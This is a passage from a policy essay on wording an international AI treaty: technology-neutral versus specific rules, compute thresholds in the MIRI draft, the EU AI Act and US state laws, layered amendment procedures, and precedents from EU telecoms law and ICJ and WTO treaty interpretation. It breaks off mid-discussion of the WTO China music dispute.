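Legal scholars have also defended specific wording for reasons unconnected with arms control. Greenberg studied American copyright law, whose basic rules had been technology-neutral for four decades. Congress had nevertheless revised the law countless times, and courts had applied it inconsistently to technologies that were essentially equivalent. Greenberg concluded that neutrality is often self-defeating. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply to Greenberg, sets out the four problems behind this conclusion:

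- **Prediction.** Legislators cannot foresee what it will cost to apply old rules to a new technology. They are like a farmer who can imagine a sharper plough but not a combustion engine.
- **Penumbra.** General words have blurred edges. In a famous example by the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and it is unclear whether an ambulance may enter. Legislators who believe that a neutral law needs no updating may leave people to fight over its edges in court for years.
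- **Perspective.** As in the Aereo case, results depend on what a judge chooses to compare. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying for it, but courts found different legal grounds for holding them liable, partly because the systems worked differently.
- **Pretence.** Applying old rules to new businesses can protect established companies from competition, so the law is not neutral in its effects.

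All four could arise under an AI treaty. Two governments, for example, could reasonably compare the same new machine with different older ones.

Under Greenberg's remedy, "technological discrimination", legislators would write rules specific to known categories of technology but neutrally worded within each category. Courts or agencies would decide whether an invention belonged to one of them. In copyright, the owner of a technology that fitted no category would usually pay a fee set by an agency, so that copyright holders received some money but could not shut the technology down.

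Linford accepts much of the criticism of technology-neutral law but doubts that technology-specific categories would solve the problem. Each category would have unclear boundaries, so the law would exchange one penumbra for "a plethora of penumbrae". Copyright holders might have to wait for an agency to confirm that they had any rights against a new technology. Linford also rejects the charge of pretence, because Congress deliberately chose to apply the same law to old and new technologies.

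The MIRI draft supports Linford's point about edges. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then wants to use the same amount again. The draft's limits cover this, because the total exceeds 10^24 if the extra work continues the original training, and the extra work alone exceeds 10^23 if it counts as post-training. But the developer could instead propose nine separate post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every run would be below the limit, and the definitions contain no rule for adding them up, although together they would total about 8 × 10^23. Inspectors could still refuse permission, because each run is above the monitoring threshold, but that would depend on their judgement rather than on the numerical limit.

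Drafters could close this gap by adding a sentence, but they have no comparable way to settle in advance what "catastrophic harm" means. A treaty with many small uncertainties may therefore still be easier to apply than one with a single large uncertainty, provided someone keeps fixing the small ones.

### Laws that expire with their technology

The legal scholar Paul Ohm sees an advantage in specific laws going out of date. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Texas Law Review, 2010), Ohm argues that the US Congress should write specific laws on government surveillance much more often. He says technology-neutral laws avoid covering too little by covering too much, and give the executive branch power that Congress should keep.

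Neutral wording can let regulators extend a law to technologies that legislators hardly discussed, as happened with a 1994 wiretapping law. Congress required telecommunications companies to design their systems so that the authorities could carry out lawful wiretaps. The hearings were almost entirely about digital telephone switches, but the law's wording was technology-neutral. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband internet and internet telephone services, despite objections from privacy groups, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

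A technology-specific law has what Ohm calls a "technology sunset". It stops giving officials clear authority when people move to a new technology, rather than ending on a fixed date as it would under an ordinary sunset clause. Officials then have to go back to Congress, which can examine the new technology before deciding what to allow. One surveillance law originally covered devices that recorded the numbers dialled on a telephone line. In 2001 Congress extended it to all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", and so gave up its part in later decisions about new means of communication.

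The argument relies on other rules to fill the gap when a specific law lapses. In the United States the most important is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Courts apply it to new technologies in fairly neutral terms. Its exact meaning is often unclear, which Ohm considers useful because it makes government lawyers cautious. Telephone and internet companies are a further check, since they fear lawsuits if they help with surveillance that no law clearly permits. Ohm accepts that specific statutes would be unworkable without neutral rules behind them.

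Ohm also warns against too much detail. Congress once ordered reports on the use of "DCS 1000", the name of a single FBI program for monitoring internet traffic. Ohm would have described the technology one or two steps more generally, perhaps as a "packet-capture device". The MIRI draft roughly follows this advice by using the H100 only as a unit of measurement.

### Would a treaty expire usefully?

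Ohm's distrust of the executive applies well to treaties. Just as general wording in a surveillance law is interpreted by the agencies that want to eavesdrop, general wording in an AI treaty would be interpreted by governments whose own companies and armed forces may want more powerful models. Those governments have less room to excuse themselves later if they have agreed to a number.

The technology sunset is much harder to transfer to treaties. A majority in Congress can replace an outdated statute if the president agrees, but no national legislature can rewrite a treaty alone. A state that benefits from a gap in the treaty can refuse to close it.

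A compute limit also creates the opposite incentives to the laws that mainly concern Ohm, which authorise surveillance. When a surveillance law becomes outdated, the agency loses its clear permission. Ohm expects officials to hesitate, and the agency has a reason to ask for new permission. A compute limit is a prohibition, so developers who find a method it does not cover are usually free to continue, and neither they nor their government has any reason to ask for new talks. International law does little to restrain them in the meantime. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed, so states are generally free to do what no rule forbids.

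Drafters can partly solve this by prohibiting techniques by default. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. A developer who invents a new technique must ask the coalition's technical body to add it, much as Ohm's officials must return to Congress. The general ban in Article I still applies, as the Fourth Amendment does in Ohm's argument. The drawback is that innovation in larger models would depend on the approval of two rivals, the United States and China, because each can veto changes to the list and refuse permission for individual runs.

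The approved list also has no effect on training below 10^22 FLOP, so a new method that produced dangerous abilities with very little compute would fall outside both the list and the numerical limits. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research into more efficient training and into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. To enforce these restrictions, governments would have to find out what researchers were working on, which they cannot do by counting chips.

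## The case for combining a general duty with amendable technical detail

A treaty can contain both kinds of wording. Its main text can set a general duty, such as preventing AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, while an annex gives the compute figures, chip definitions and inspection methods. This is layered drafting if the parties can change the annex more easily than the main text. Supporters hope the general duty will cover dangers the figures miss, and the figures will give inspectors something to check.

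How well this combination works depends largely on how the parties amend the technical detail. An outdated figure may stay in force for a long time if every state must agree to change it. If a few governments or officials can decide, the new figure may bind states that never accepted it.

### A framework with some details filled in

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, start from the framework convention, the form the Council of Europe chose. In their definition, states first agree on general duties and set up institutions, then add specific rules in later treaties called protocols. The alternative, which they call "piecemeal", is a series of separate, detailed treaties on single problems.

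A global framework could keep the United States, China and their partners in one system. Villalobos and Maas think that without it, one group of states might conclude a treaty on model safety and another a rival treaty on sharing the benefits of AI. Leaving details until later would also give negotiators time to learn about the technology. A hurried, detailed treaty could lock in poor rules for decades, because states rarely manage to amend a treaty with many parties.

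Protocols, however, can take a decade or more to follow their parent convention. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, but the Kyoto Protocol followed only in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The first protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity took ten years. The ozone treaties were much faster, with the Montreal Protocol entering into force about four months after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who sees the need for a framework as a sign of political deadlock that will probably slow negotiations on the protocols too. Some governments will also treat the vague minimum as all they have to do.

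Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention. It would cover most international questions about AI, but it would contain specific obligations and ways to enforce them wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste similarly set detailed rules for moving waste across borders and left liability for a later protocol. The AI convention would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and an institution would check compliance from the start. If governments would not accept full verification, the convention could begin with a basic system that the conference of the parties develops without a new protocol.

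The hybrid works only if states agree on something specific enough to write down. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but a government can vote for those words without accepting any particular test of safety. They also suggest that states could ban some highly advanced systems, such as those able to plan over long periods. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which would make such a ban much harder to negotiate today. Agreement can become harder to reach while negotiations continue, which is a reason to settle some obligations early.

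Each state must ratify a protocol separately, which protects its right to refuse but causes much of the delay. An annex or a decision can take effect faster. The European Union's AI Act is the fullest binding example of this approach in AI law.

### How the EU added a number to a law about uses

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly to companies in all 27 member states. Those states had already given EU institutions the power to make such laws. The Act can therefore show how layered wording works in practice, but it can't show that rival powers would agree to such wording.

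The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones in areas such as education and policing, and left most others alone. It had no rules for general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, added a chapter on them during the negotiations. By then ChatGPT had made the gap obvious, because a model that can write poems, computer code and legal advice can't be classified by a single use.

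In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to stricter rules for the most powerful models. They argued that such rules would break the Act's technology neutrality, since the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. They preferred codes of conduct for the developers. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, made a similar complaint. The three governments were right that a rule for one class of models is not neutral, but without one the Act would have placed few duties on the companies that build the models and would have mainly regulated those who later put them to risky uses.

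Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must supply technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The legal text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows how the drafters layered the test for systemic risk:

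- **A general test.** A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- **A number.** The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.
- **A power to amend.** The Commission must change the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, and can add benchmarks and other indicators.

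The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Parliament and the Council do not have to vote for it, but either can block it within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

### Arguing with the presumption

A provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the reason given in the Act's recitals is that developers allocate computing resources before training begins, so they should know in advance that a model will cross the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, proposes that providers notify when they commit the resources for training. It also calls for clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be that it will exceed the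 threshold.

A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model performs badly because the training data was poor. The company could submit test results showing that the model is far behind the leading ones. The burden of proof is on the company, and the additional duties apply if the Commission finds its arguments too weak.

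The Commission can also correct the opposite mistake by designating a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data and the number of business users. The threshold therefore determines who has to argue first, but not which models are ultimately classed as dangerous.

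The MIRI draft also attaches a presumption to its compute limits but has no comparable procedure for rebutting it. A developer who wants an exception must get permission before training. This stricter rule makes sense because a mistaken exemption under a treaty against superintelligence might be impossible to correct. If the Commission wrongly accepts a rebuttal, a risky model is spared some testing and reporting, but the Commission can still designate it later.

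### A figure that did not move

The EU threshold dates from the 2023 negotiations. Bertuzzi (July 2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

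According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had still not committed by the following spring to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months. The European Parliament and Council then amended the Act itself through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July. The AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25 and shows no amendment to Article 51. The Commission does not appear to have changed the figure by early December.

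The EU had a fast procedure for updating the threshold but did not use it for at least two years after the Act became law. The Commission must update the threshold only "when necessary", and it decides when that is. It also had a reason to wait, since companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them. In a treaty, such a delay would be more dangerous if the outdated threshold were too high, because developers could lawfully train dangerous models until the parties lowered it.

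Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews, with continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups. Treaty drafters could add a consequence for missing a review. For instance, the limit could automatically fall by half every two years unless the parties voted to keep it. Governments that wanted to avoid a stricter limit would then have a reason to attend the review.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, argues that the compute threshold departs from technological neutrality and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. It also observes that developers increasingly build models from one another's outputs and combine several in a single product, while the Act assumes a fairly simple chain from model to system to user. If compute no longer predicts what a model can do, changing the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 or 10^26 would help little, and the Commission would need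 to use its power to add other indicators.

The EU has had more serious trouble with another layer of detail, its technical standards. Providers of high-risk systems have general duties on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, and the Commission asked two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for them. European Parliament Research reports that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The delay was one reason why the Digital Omnibus postponed some of the duties to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, even though a general duty is supposed to apply while the details change. A treaty could avoid this by including provisional figures, even rough ones, that apply from the first day.

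### Wider or narrower

In a 2025 study in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Ojanen examined whether technology neutrality made the AI Act more likely to last. Ojanen qualitatively analysed nine policy documents, including the final Act, that referred explicitly to technology neutrality or "future-proof" law. Ojanen studied how EU institutions, companies and civil society groups framed the two ideas and what they used them to justify, then examined the Act's definition of AI, treatment of risk and enforcement.

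The documents often treated "neutral" and "future-proof" as almost the same thing. Industry groups tended to emphasise room for innovation, while civil society groups wanted a law that would keep protecting people as the technology changed. Groups used the principle of technology neutrality to support their own interests, usually without defining it.

Ojanen concludes that a law's durability depends on whether its provisions widen or narrow its scope as technology develops. The general definition of AI widened the Act because it can cover systems built with new methods. The specific chapter on general-purpose models also widened it, because an Act limited to particular uses would already have been badly out of date. By contrast, the Commission can add new high-risk uses only within the areas the Act already lists, which narrows the law even though the list names uses rather than technologies.

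Documents about a law can show how people argued for it and what its text makes possible, but not how well it works as technology changes. Ojanen accepts this and calls the Act's durability "merely potential". The choice of documents also matters, because people who mention neutrality in a policy paper are often using it to support their position.

The test is still useful for treaties, because the same number can widen or narrow a treaty's scope depending on the wording around it. If a treaty says "prevent catastrophic harm, and in particular do not train above 10^24 FLOP", the number adds a clear case to a broad duty. If it says only "do not train above 10^24 FLOP", the treaty leaves all training below that threshold unrestricted. A wider scope is not always better, though, because a treaty that covered every spellchecker would last a long time but waste much of its inspectors' attention.

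### Compute and the developer's revenue

American states have combined a compute threshold with a measure of the company's size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute used for later modifications such as fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer" and must publish certain information about it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

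New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 targeted developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law. The amended version requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

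These tests can give surprising results. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to report incidents in California but would not need a framework. A company with $100 billion in revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside SB 53, although the EU would presume the model posed a systemic risk.

The difference comes from how each law combines its tests. California's heaviest duties apply only if both the model and the company are large, which narrows the law's scope. The EU covers more models than a compute test alone would, because a model can also qualify through a Commission decision. California's legislators accepted the narrower scope to spare small companies the cost of compliance. They also kept control of the definitions. A state department must review them every year, beginning by January 2027, but it can only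 recommend changes to the legislature.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and argue for regulating the developer instead of the model. Their rules would apply to companies that cross a threshold, such as a set amount of annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that a model's training compute is an uncertain guide to its dangers, particularly now that models gain abilities from additional computation at inference. They add that some of the most serious risks arise from what a company does before it releases a model, such as using a powerful model internally or failing to protect it from theft. They also favor a spending threshold because it would exempt small companies and academics who build on existing models. Financial regulators already supervise large banks as institutions, without waiting for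 evidence that a particular loan or account is dangerous.

A threshold based on spending or revenue would probably become outdated more slowly than one based on FLOP, because a company at the frontier will be large whichever technique it uses. SB 53 partly takes this approach. For example, it requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. But a developer-based rule would not cover a small group that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model, and a revenue test would also not cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

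The gap would be much larger in a treaty. States need to restrain one another's armies and public laboratories, which have budgets but no revenue. Governments can hide those budgets more easily than a publicly traded company can hide its sales. Negotiators could still use a developer-based test to place additional duties on private companies, but they could not safely use it to decide who may train a superintelligence.

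### Thirty days, then a vote

The EU gave its Commission months to change a number, while the MIRI draft, whose limits would bind every party, allows a change within a day. Both versions of the draft give emergency powers to the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body.

Suppose the technical body tests a permitted model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and finds that it gives expert help with biological weapons. The Director-General could immediately lower the limit on training from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, on the ground that waiting would pose a security risk. Each government would then have to stop larger runs in its territory. After 30 days, the limit would return to 10^24 FLOP unless an Executive Council approved the change. The same procedure applies to the permitted size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research.

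The two versions give the Council very different powers:

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | The United States and China at first, with room for others | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | All Council members must agree | A majority of members voting is enough if they reach no consensus within 24 hours |
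| Amending the main text | The Council decides by consensus | Every party must accept, or the Council recommends the change and no party rejects it within 90 days |

In the book-site version, ten members, or two-thirds of the Council, must be present. If all ten voted, six could set the limit for the whole world, even against the United States and China. The main text would be far harder to change, since a single party could block an amendment, which makes this version a fairly pure example of layered drafting. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the same two governments control both the limit and the main text, so the distinction matters much less.

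Scher and colleagues keep the number of decision-makers small so that the leading powers can act quickly. They also consider it an advantage that nobody can relax a threshold without consensus. But the same rule makes it difficult to tighten one permanently. In the example above, either the United States or China could restore the looser limit after 30 days by withholding its approval. Each Council member also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, so one of them might be able to end the change even earlier.

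Drafters could reverse the default, so that a stricter limit stayed in place until the Council voted to remove it. Under a consensus rule, one government could then keep a needless restriction in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues worry about "overzealous actors" imposing restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit, and give this as a reason for careful review. Under either version, a real treaty would still have to specify whether the Director-General could impose the same change again on day 31.

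Both versions also schedule a review conference every three years. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has relied on such conferences, held every five years, but its parties have never amended it, which is an argument for putting technical figures outside the main text.

### Consent in advance

The most basic objection to layered drafting is that it can bind states to rules they have not accepted. A parliament might approve a treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP, only for the threshold to drop to 10^22 three years later without another vote in that parliament.

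Supporters reply that the parliament also approved the procedure. States have already accepted a similar arrangement in the Montreal Protocol, which allows a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries to adjust the schedule for phasing out a listed chemical. The adjustment binds all the parties after about six months, without new ratifications. In practice, the parties have made their adjustments by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

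This precedent supports a limited delegation. The parties to the Montreal Protocol knew which chemicals a majority could restrict further and how the process would end. An AI treaty could copy this by fixing a range. The Council could move the limit anywhere between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, while a figure outside the range would need an amendment. When they joined, states would know the strictest rule they could face. However, a breakthrough in training methods could make even 10^23 FLOP too high, and lowering the limit further would then be as slow as amending any other treaty.

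The MIRI draft makes another common reply, that a state can leave if it dislikes a new rule, rather weak. A party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states may act against it afterwards, by force as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence. These provisions are meant to stop a state from joining, learning what its rivals are doing and leaving with its chips. But the harder it is to leave, the more a state needs a say in the rules it must obey. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a country outside the Council, such as India or Brazil, would have no vote on the limit.

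National courts may also refuse to enforce later changes to a treaty's limits. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a case about a pesticide under the Montreal Protocol, an American appeals court refused to treat a later decision of the parties as law that American courts could enforce. It saw constitutional difficulties in letting an international body make such law. A Director-General's emergency order could meet the same obstacle, and 30 days is very little time to pass a statute. Governments would need to pass laws in advance that let their own officials enforce each new limit. Parliaments would then be delegating power to those officials as well as to an international body.

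### Who decides what is technical

Layered drafting also shifts power to people few voters have heard of. Ojanen criticises the EU for relying on CEN and CENELEC, private bodies in which industry has great influence, to decide what "accuracy" or "human oversight" requires, because those decisions affect people's rights. Ojanen also argues that the Commission's power to amend parts of the Act without a new legislative process helps the law keep up with technology but is democratically problematic. Regulators who depend on companies for information face another difficulty, because companies have an incentive to understate the risks they find.

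Neutral wording involves the same transfer of power, because somebody still has to interpret it. When a figure is published, everyone can at least see what the officials have decided. France and Germany could argue for a higher EU threshold because they knew exactly what the existing one was.

That dispute also shows that little of the decision is purely technical. Experts can measure what models trained with 10^23 FLOP can do, but how much risk to accept and whose companies should bear the cost are political questions. The MIRI draft partly separates the two. Its technical body can test permitted models itself, so it does not rely only on developers' reports, and the Council makes the lasting decision on any threshold. The emergency power weakens this separation for 30 days. That may be reasonable if a delay could be disastrous, but the drafters could reduce the problem by allowing emergency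 changes only when they tighten the rules. The present wording requires that inaction pose a security risk, which implies this limit but does not state it.

### When the duty and the number disagree

A developer may stay below a treaty's compute threshold and still create the danger that the general duty forbids. For example, someone might discover an extremely efficient method and use 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train a system that could become a superintelligence. The MIRI draft's general ban covers this, but its Article IV allows training below 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval. The developer's government could argue that the developer followed the specific rule, and lawyers often prefer a specific rule to a general one when the two conflict.

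Drafters can prevent this argument by stating which layer prevails. They could write that staying below a figure in the annex does not excuse a party from the general duty. This would make compliance somewhat less certain, because a government could obey every number and still be accused of violating the treaty. If that happened often, the numbers would be much less useful to states that want to prove their good faith.

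The EU's solution preserves more certainty. A model below 10^25 FLOP does not carry the additional duties until the Commission finds that it has high-impact capabilities or designates it, so its developer can rely on the number in the meantime. However, the Act ties "high impact capabilities" to the most advanced models, so the general test becomes more demanding as those models improve, while the figure stays the same. More and more models that are nowhere near the frontier are therefore likely to cross 10^25 FLOP, and their providers will have to ask for an exception that the legislators meant for exceptional cases.

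A treaty could use an arrangement like the EU's for models below the limit. The technical body would order a pause as soon as it found a dangerous model, and the parties would argue about the proper limit afterwards. The MIRI draft's emergency power could pause new training runs this way, but not copies of a model already trained below the old limit.

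## Does general wording last? Telecommunications rules and trade treaties

No AI treaty has been in force long enough to show which kind of wording lasts, but some older laws have. In telecommunications, European legislators used both a technology-specific rule and a neutral one, and the two overlapped for some years. Trade treaties provide evidence about how general wording lasts when states cannot easily amend it, and about who decides what it covers when technology changes.

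### Radio frequencies for one standard

In the 1980s European countries ran incompatible mobile phone systems, so a driver with a car phone often lost service at the border. *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987), usually called the GSM Directive, required member states to reserve radio frequencies around 900 MHz exclusively for one digital service by January 1991. The Council of the European Communities thought the service could realistically take over the whole band within ten years of that date.

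A rule can be technology-specific in its effect without naming a technology. The directive does not mention GSM. It describes a digital service that follows "a common specification" in every member state and that customers from one country can also use in the others. Several systems would have fitted this description, but the reservation was for a single specification, so once Europe had settled on GSM, every other system was shut out.

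GSM was a commercial success. Bach (2000), in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, credits the single standard with giving European equipment makers a large market. North American operators, by contrast, could choose among four digital standards, according to *Standards in Wireless Telephone Networks*. A compulsory standard has advantages in this industry because a phone is more useful when it works on more networks, and because manufacturers can invest without fearing that they have chosen the losing system.

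It is harder to tell how much of the success came from the directive. *The GSM standard* (2001) emphasises coordination among many public and private bodies, and operators might have adopted GSM even without an exclusive reservation. The American approach also had a slower benefit. One of the four standards used a technique called CDMA, and Europe later chose a wideband form of it for its next generation of phones.

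### Two years to change a rule nobody defended

That next generation, known as UMTS or 3G, offered faster mobile internet access, but the directive kept it out of the 900 MHz band. Signals at 900 MHz travel further and penetrate buildings better than those at the higher frequencies 3G had to use. According to industry figures in *EU move lends helping hand to UMTS900*, a trade press report, a 3G network at 900 MHz cost a third as much to build as one at 2,100 MHz. The Council had adopted the rule to spread mobile services across Europe, but the rule was now slowing that spread, especially in rural areas.

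The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) would have repealed the GSM Directive and left the technical conditions to the Commission, which could update them faster. Parliament and the Commission did not disagree about the substance, according to PolicyTracker's *Repeal of GSM directive delayed* (2007), but Parliament wanted to deal with the matter in a wider reform of telecoms law. A parliamentary source described a power struggle between the two institutions. In November 2008, the Commission proposed amending the directive instead, in a second *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008). The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/114/EC* (2009) ended GSM's exclusive right in September 2009, 26 months after the first proposal, and gave member states until May 2010 to comply.

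The new text is an example of layered drafting. It names GSM and UMTS and cites their technical standards by number, but it also allows any other land-based system that can share the band with GSM, on conditions set by the Commission. The European Commission (2009) issued the first conditions in a separate decision. In April 2011 it amended that decision to allow LTE, the main 4G standard, so 4G needed no new directive.

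The Commission used this power within two years, but has left the AI Act's compute threshold unchanged for longer than that. One likely reason is that phone companies were losing money under the old rule and pressed for change.

### A neutral law with a hidden assumption

In 2002 EU legislators adopted the Framework Directive, which required national regulators to take "the utmost account" of the desirability of technology-neutral regulation. This duty was weak, and the GSM reservation remained in force alongside it for seven years.

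The directive's definitions mattered more because they covered networks that carry signals "by wire, by radio, by optical or by other electromagnetic means", whatever type of information they carry. Regulators could therefore keep using the same procedures when customers moved from dial-up to broadband over telephone lines, cable and fibre.

The directive fitted internet calling less well. It applied to a communications service only if the service consisted "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals". But when two people talk through an app, their internet providers carry most of the signals, and the company behind the app may carry almost none. In June 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive covered SkypeOut, which let users call ordinary telephone numbers for a fee. Skype had taken responsibility for getting those calls through and paid telephone companies to connect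 them. Eight days later the court held that the directive did not cover Gmail. The definition named no technology, but it assumed that whoever sells a communications service also carries the signals. Birnhack looks for unstated assumptions of this kind in neutral laws.

By then legislators had already written a replacement, the European Electronic Communications Code. They adopted it in 2018, and it replaced the Framework Directive in December 2020. The Code covers services that let people communicate with one another, whether or not the provider carries the signals. Services that use telephone numbers have heavier duties, such as giving callers access to emergency services.

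EU legislators have also gone back to naming a standard. A 2022 directive requires phones and many other devices to have a USB-C charging port. As with GSM, the aim was compatibility, which a neutral requirement to fit "a suitable connector" would not have achieved. This time the legislators gave the Commission the power to update the standard.

The GSM reservation, which named a specific technology, lasted 22 years before it was amended. The technology-neutral Framework Directive applied for only about 17. The GSM rule blocked a better technology, and the companies it held back complained. The Framework Directive left some new services outside the law, which suited their providers. For a treaty against AI catastrophe, a gap of this kind is more worrying than a blocked technology, because the people best placed to notice the gap are those who profit from it.

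The EU also had a legislature that could rewrite the definition and a court that could interpret it broadly until then. Treaties have no legislature, so they rely much more on how people interpret the original words.

### Which year's meaning?

International lawyers interpret treaties under Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires them to give words their "ordinary meaning" in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the words mean, and any later practice that shows such an agreement. Under Article 32, they may consult the negotiating records to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity.

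Neither article specifies whether a word's ordinary meaning is its meaning when the treaty was signed or its meaning today. Evolutionary interpretation uses today's meaning. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), a case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, explained when this approach is appropriate.

The two countries had signed a border treaty in 1858. It gave Nicaragua the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated this as "with articles of trade", which would let Costa Rican boats carry goods but not tourists. It added that in 1858 "commerce" meant only trade in goods. Costa Rica translated the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" and argued that "commerce" included almost any contact between people.

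The court accepted Costa Rica's translation, mainly because the rest of the sentence made no sense under Nicaragua's. It then rejected both countries' definitions of "commerce". Costa Rica's would have covered nearly every boat on the river, leaving the words with no effect. Nicaragua's relied on limiting the word to its 1858 meaning. The court held that when parties use a generic term in a treaty meant to last indefinitely, and must have known that the term's meaning was likely to change, they are presumed to have intended the meaning to evolve. "Commerce" is a generic term, and the right to navigate for commerce was perpetual. Costa Rican boats could therefore carry paying passengers, including tourists, but that right did not cover police boats.

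The court does not update every term. These are the examples it discussed, along with its own ruling:

| Words in dispute | Source | Meaning the court applied |
|---|---|---|
| "Dispute" | A treaty of 1836 with Morocco | Original |
| "Centre of the main channel" | An Anglo-German agreement of 1890 | Original |
| "Territorial status" | Greece's reservation to a treaty of 1928 | Present |
| "Commerce" | The treaty of 1858 | Present |

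Under this test, the meaning of "AI system" in a permanent treaty would probably evolve, since the term refers to a whole class of technology, but the figure 10^24 would not. A tribunal might treat "training run" either as a general term for building a model's abilities, whose meaning could evolve, or as a technical term with a fixed meaning, like the centre of a river channel.

The court also refused to read Costa Rica's right narrowly merely because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. Likewise, states that accept a restriction in an AI treaty give up the freedom that the *Lotus* case would otherwise leave them on that point, and they cannot insist on the narrowest reading of the restriction.

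Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, found the court's method confused, as Opinio Juris reported in *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009). One weakness is that the court presumed an intention without evidence that the negotiators of 1858 had thought about the question. The case is also only indirect evidence about new technology, because the change was mostly in how the word was used. Nicaragua admitted that boats already carried passengers on the San Juan at a profit in 1858.

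### Music without discs

The World Trade Organization (WTO) dealt with a technological change more directly later that year. Under the WTO's agreement on services (GATS), each member has a schedule, which lists the markets it will open to foreign companies. When China joined in 2001, its schedule included "sound recording distribution services". China later let domestic companies distribute music online but barred companies with foreign investment. The United States argued that this broke China's promise of equal treatment.

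China replied that it had promised to open only the market for physical products such as CDs. It cited dictionaries that define a "recording" as the object on which sound is recorded, and "distribution" as the supply of goods. It argued that the words should keep their meaning from 2001, because GATS lets countries open their markets gradually, and a commitment that expanded as the meanings of words changed would undermine that choice. As evidence that it had never meant to include online music, China pointed out that it had adopted rules for it only from 2003. Finally, it argued that if the words remained ambiguous, the reading less burdensome to China should prevail.

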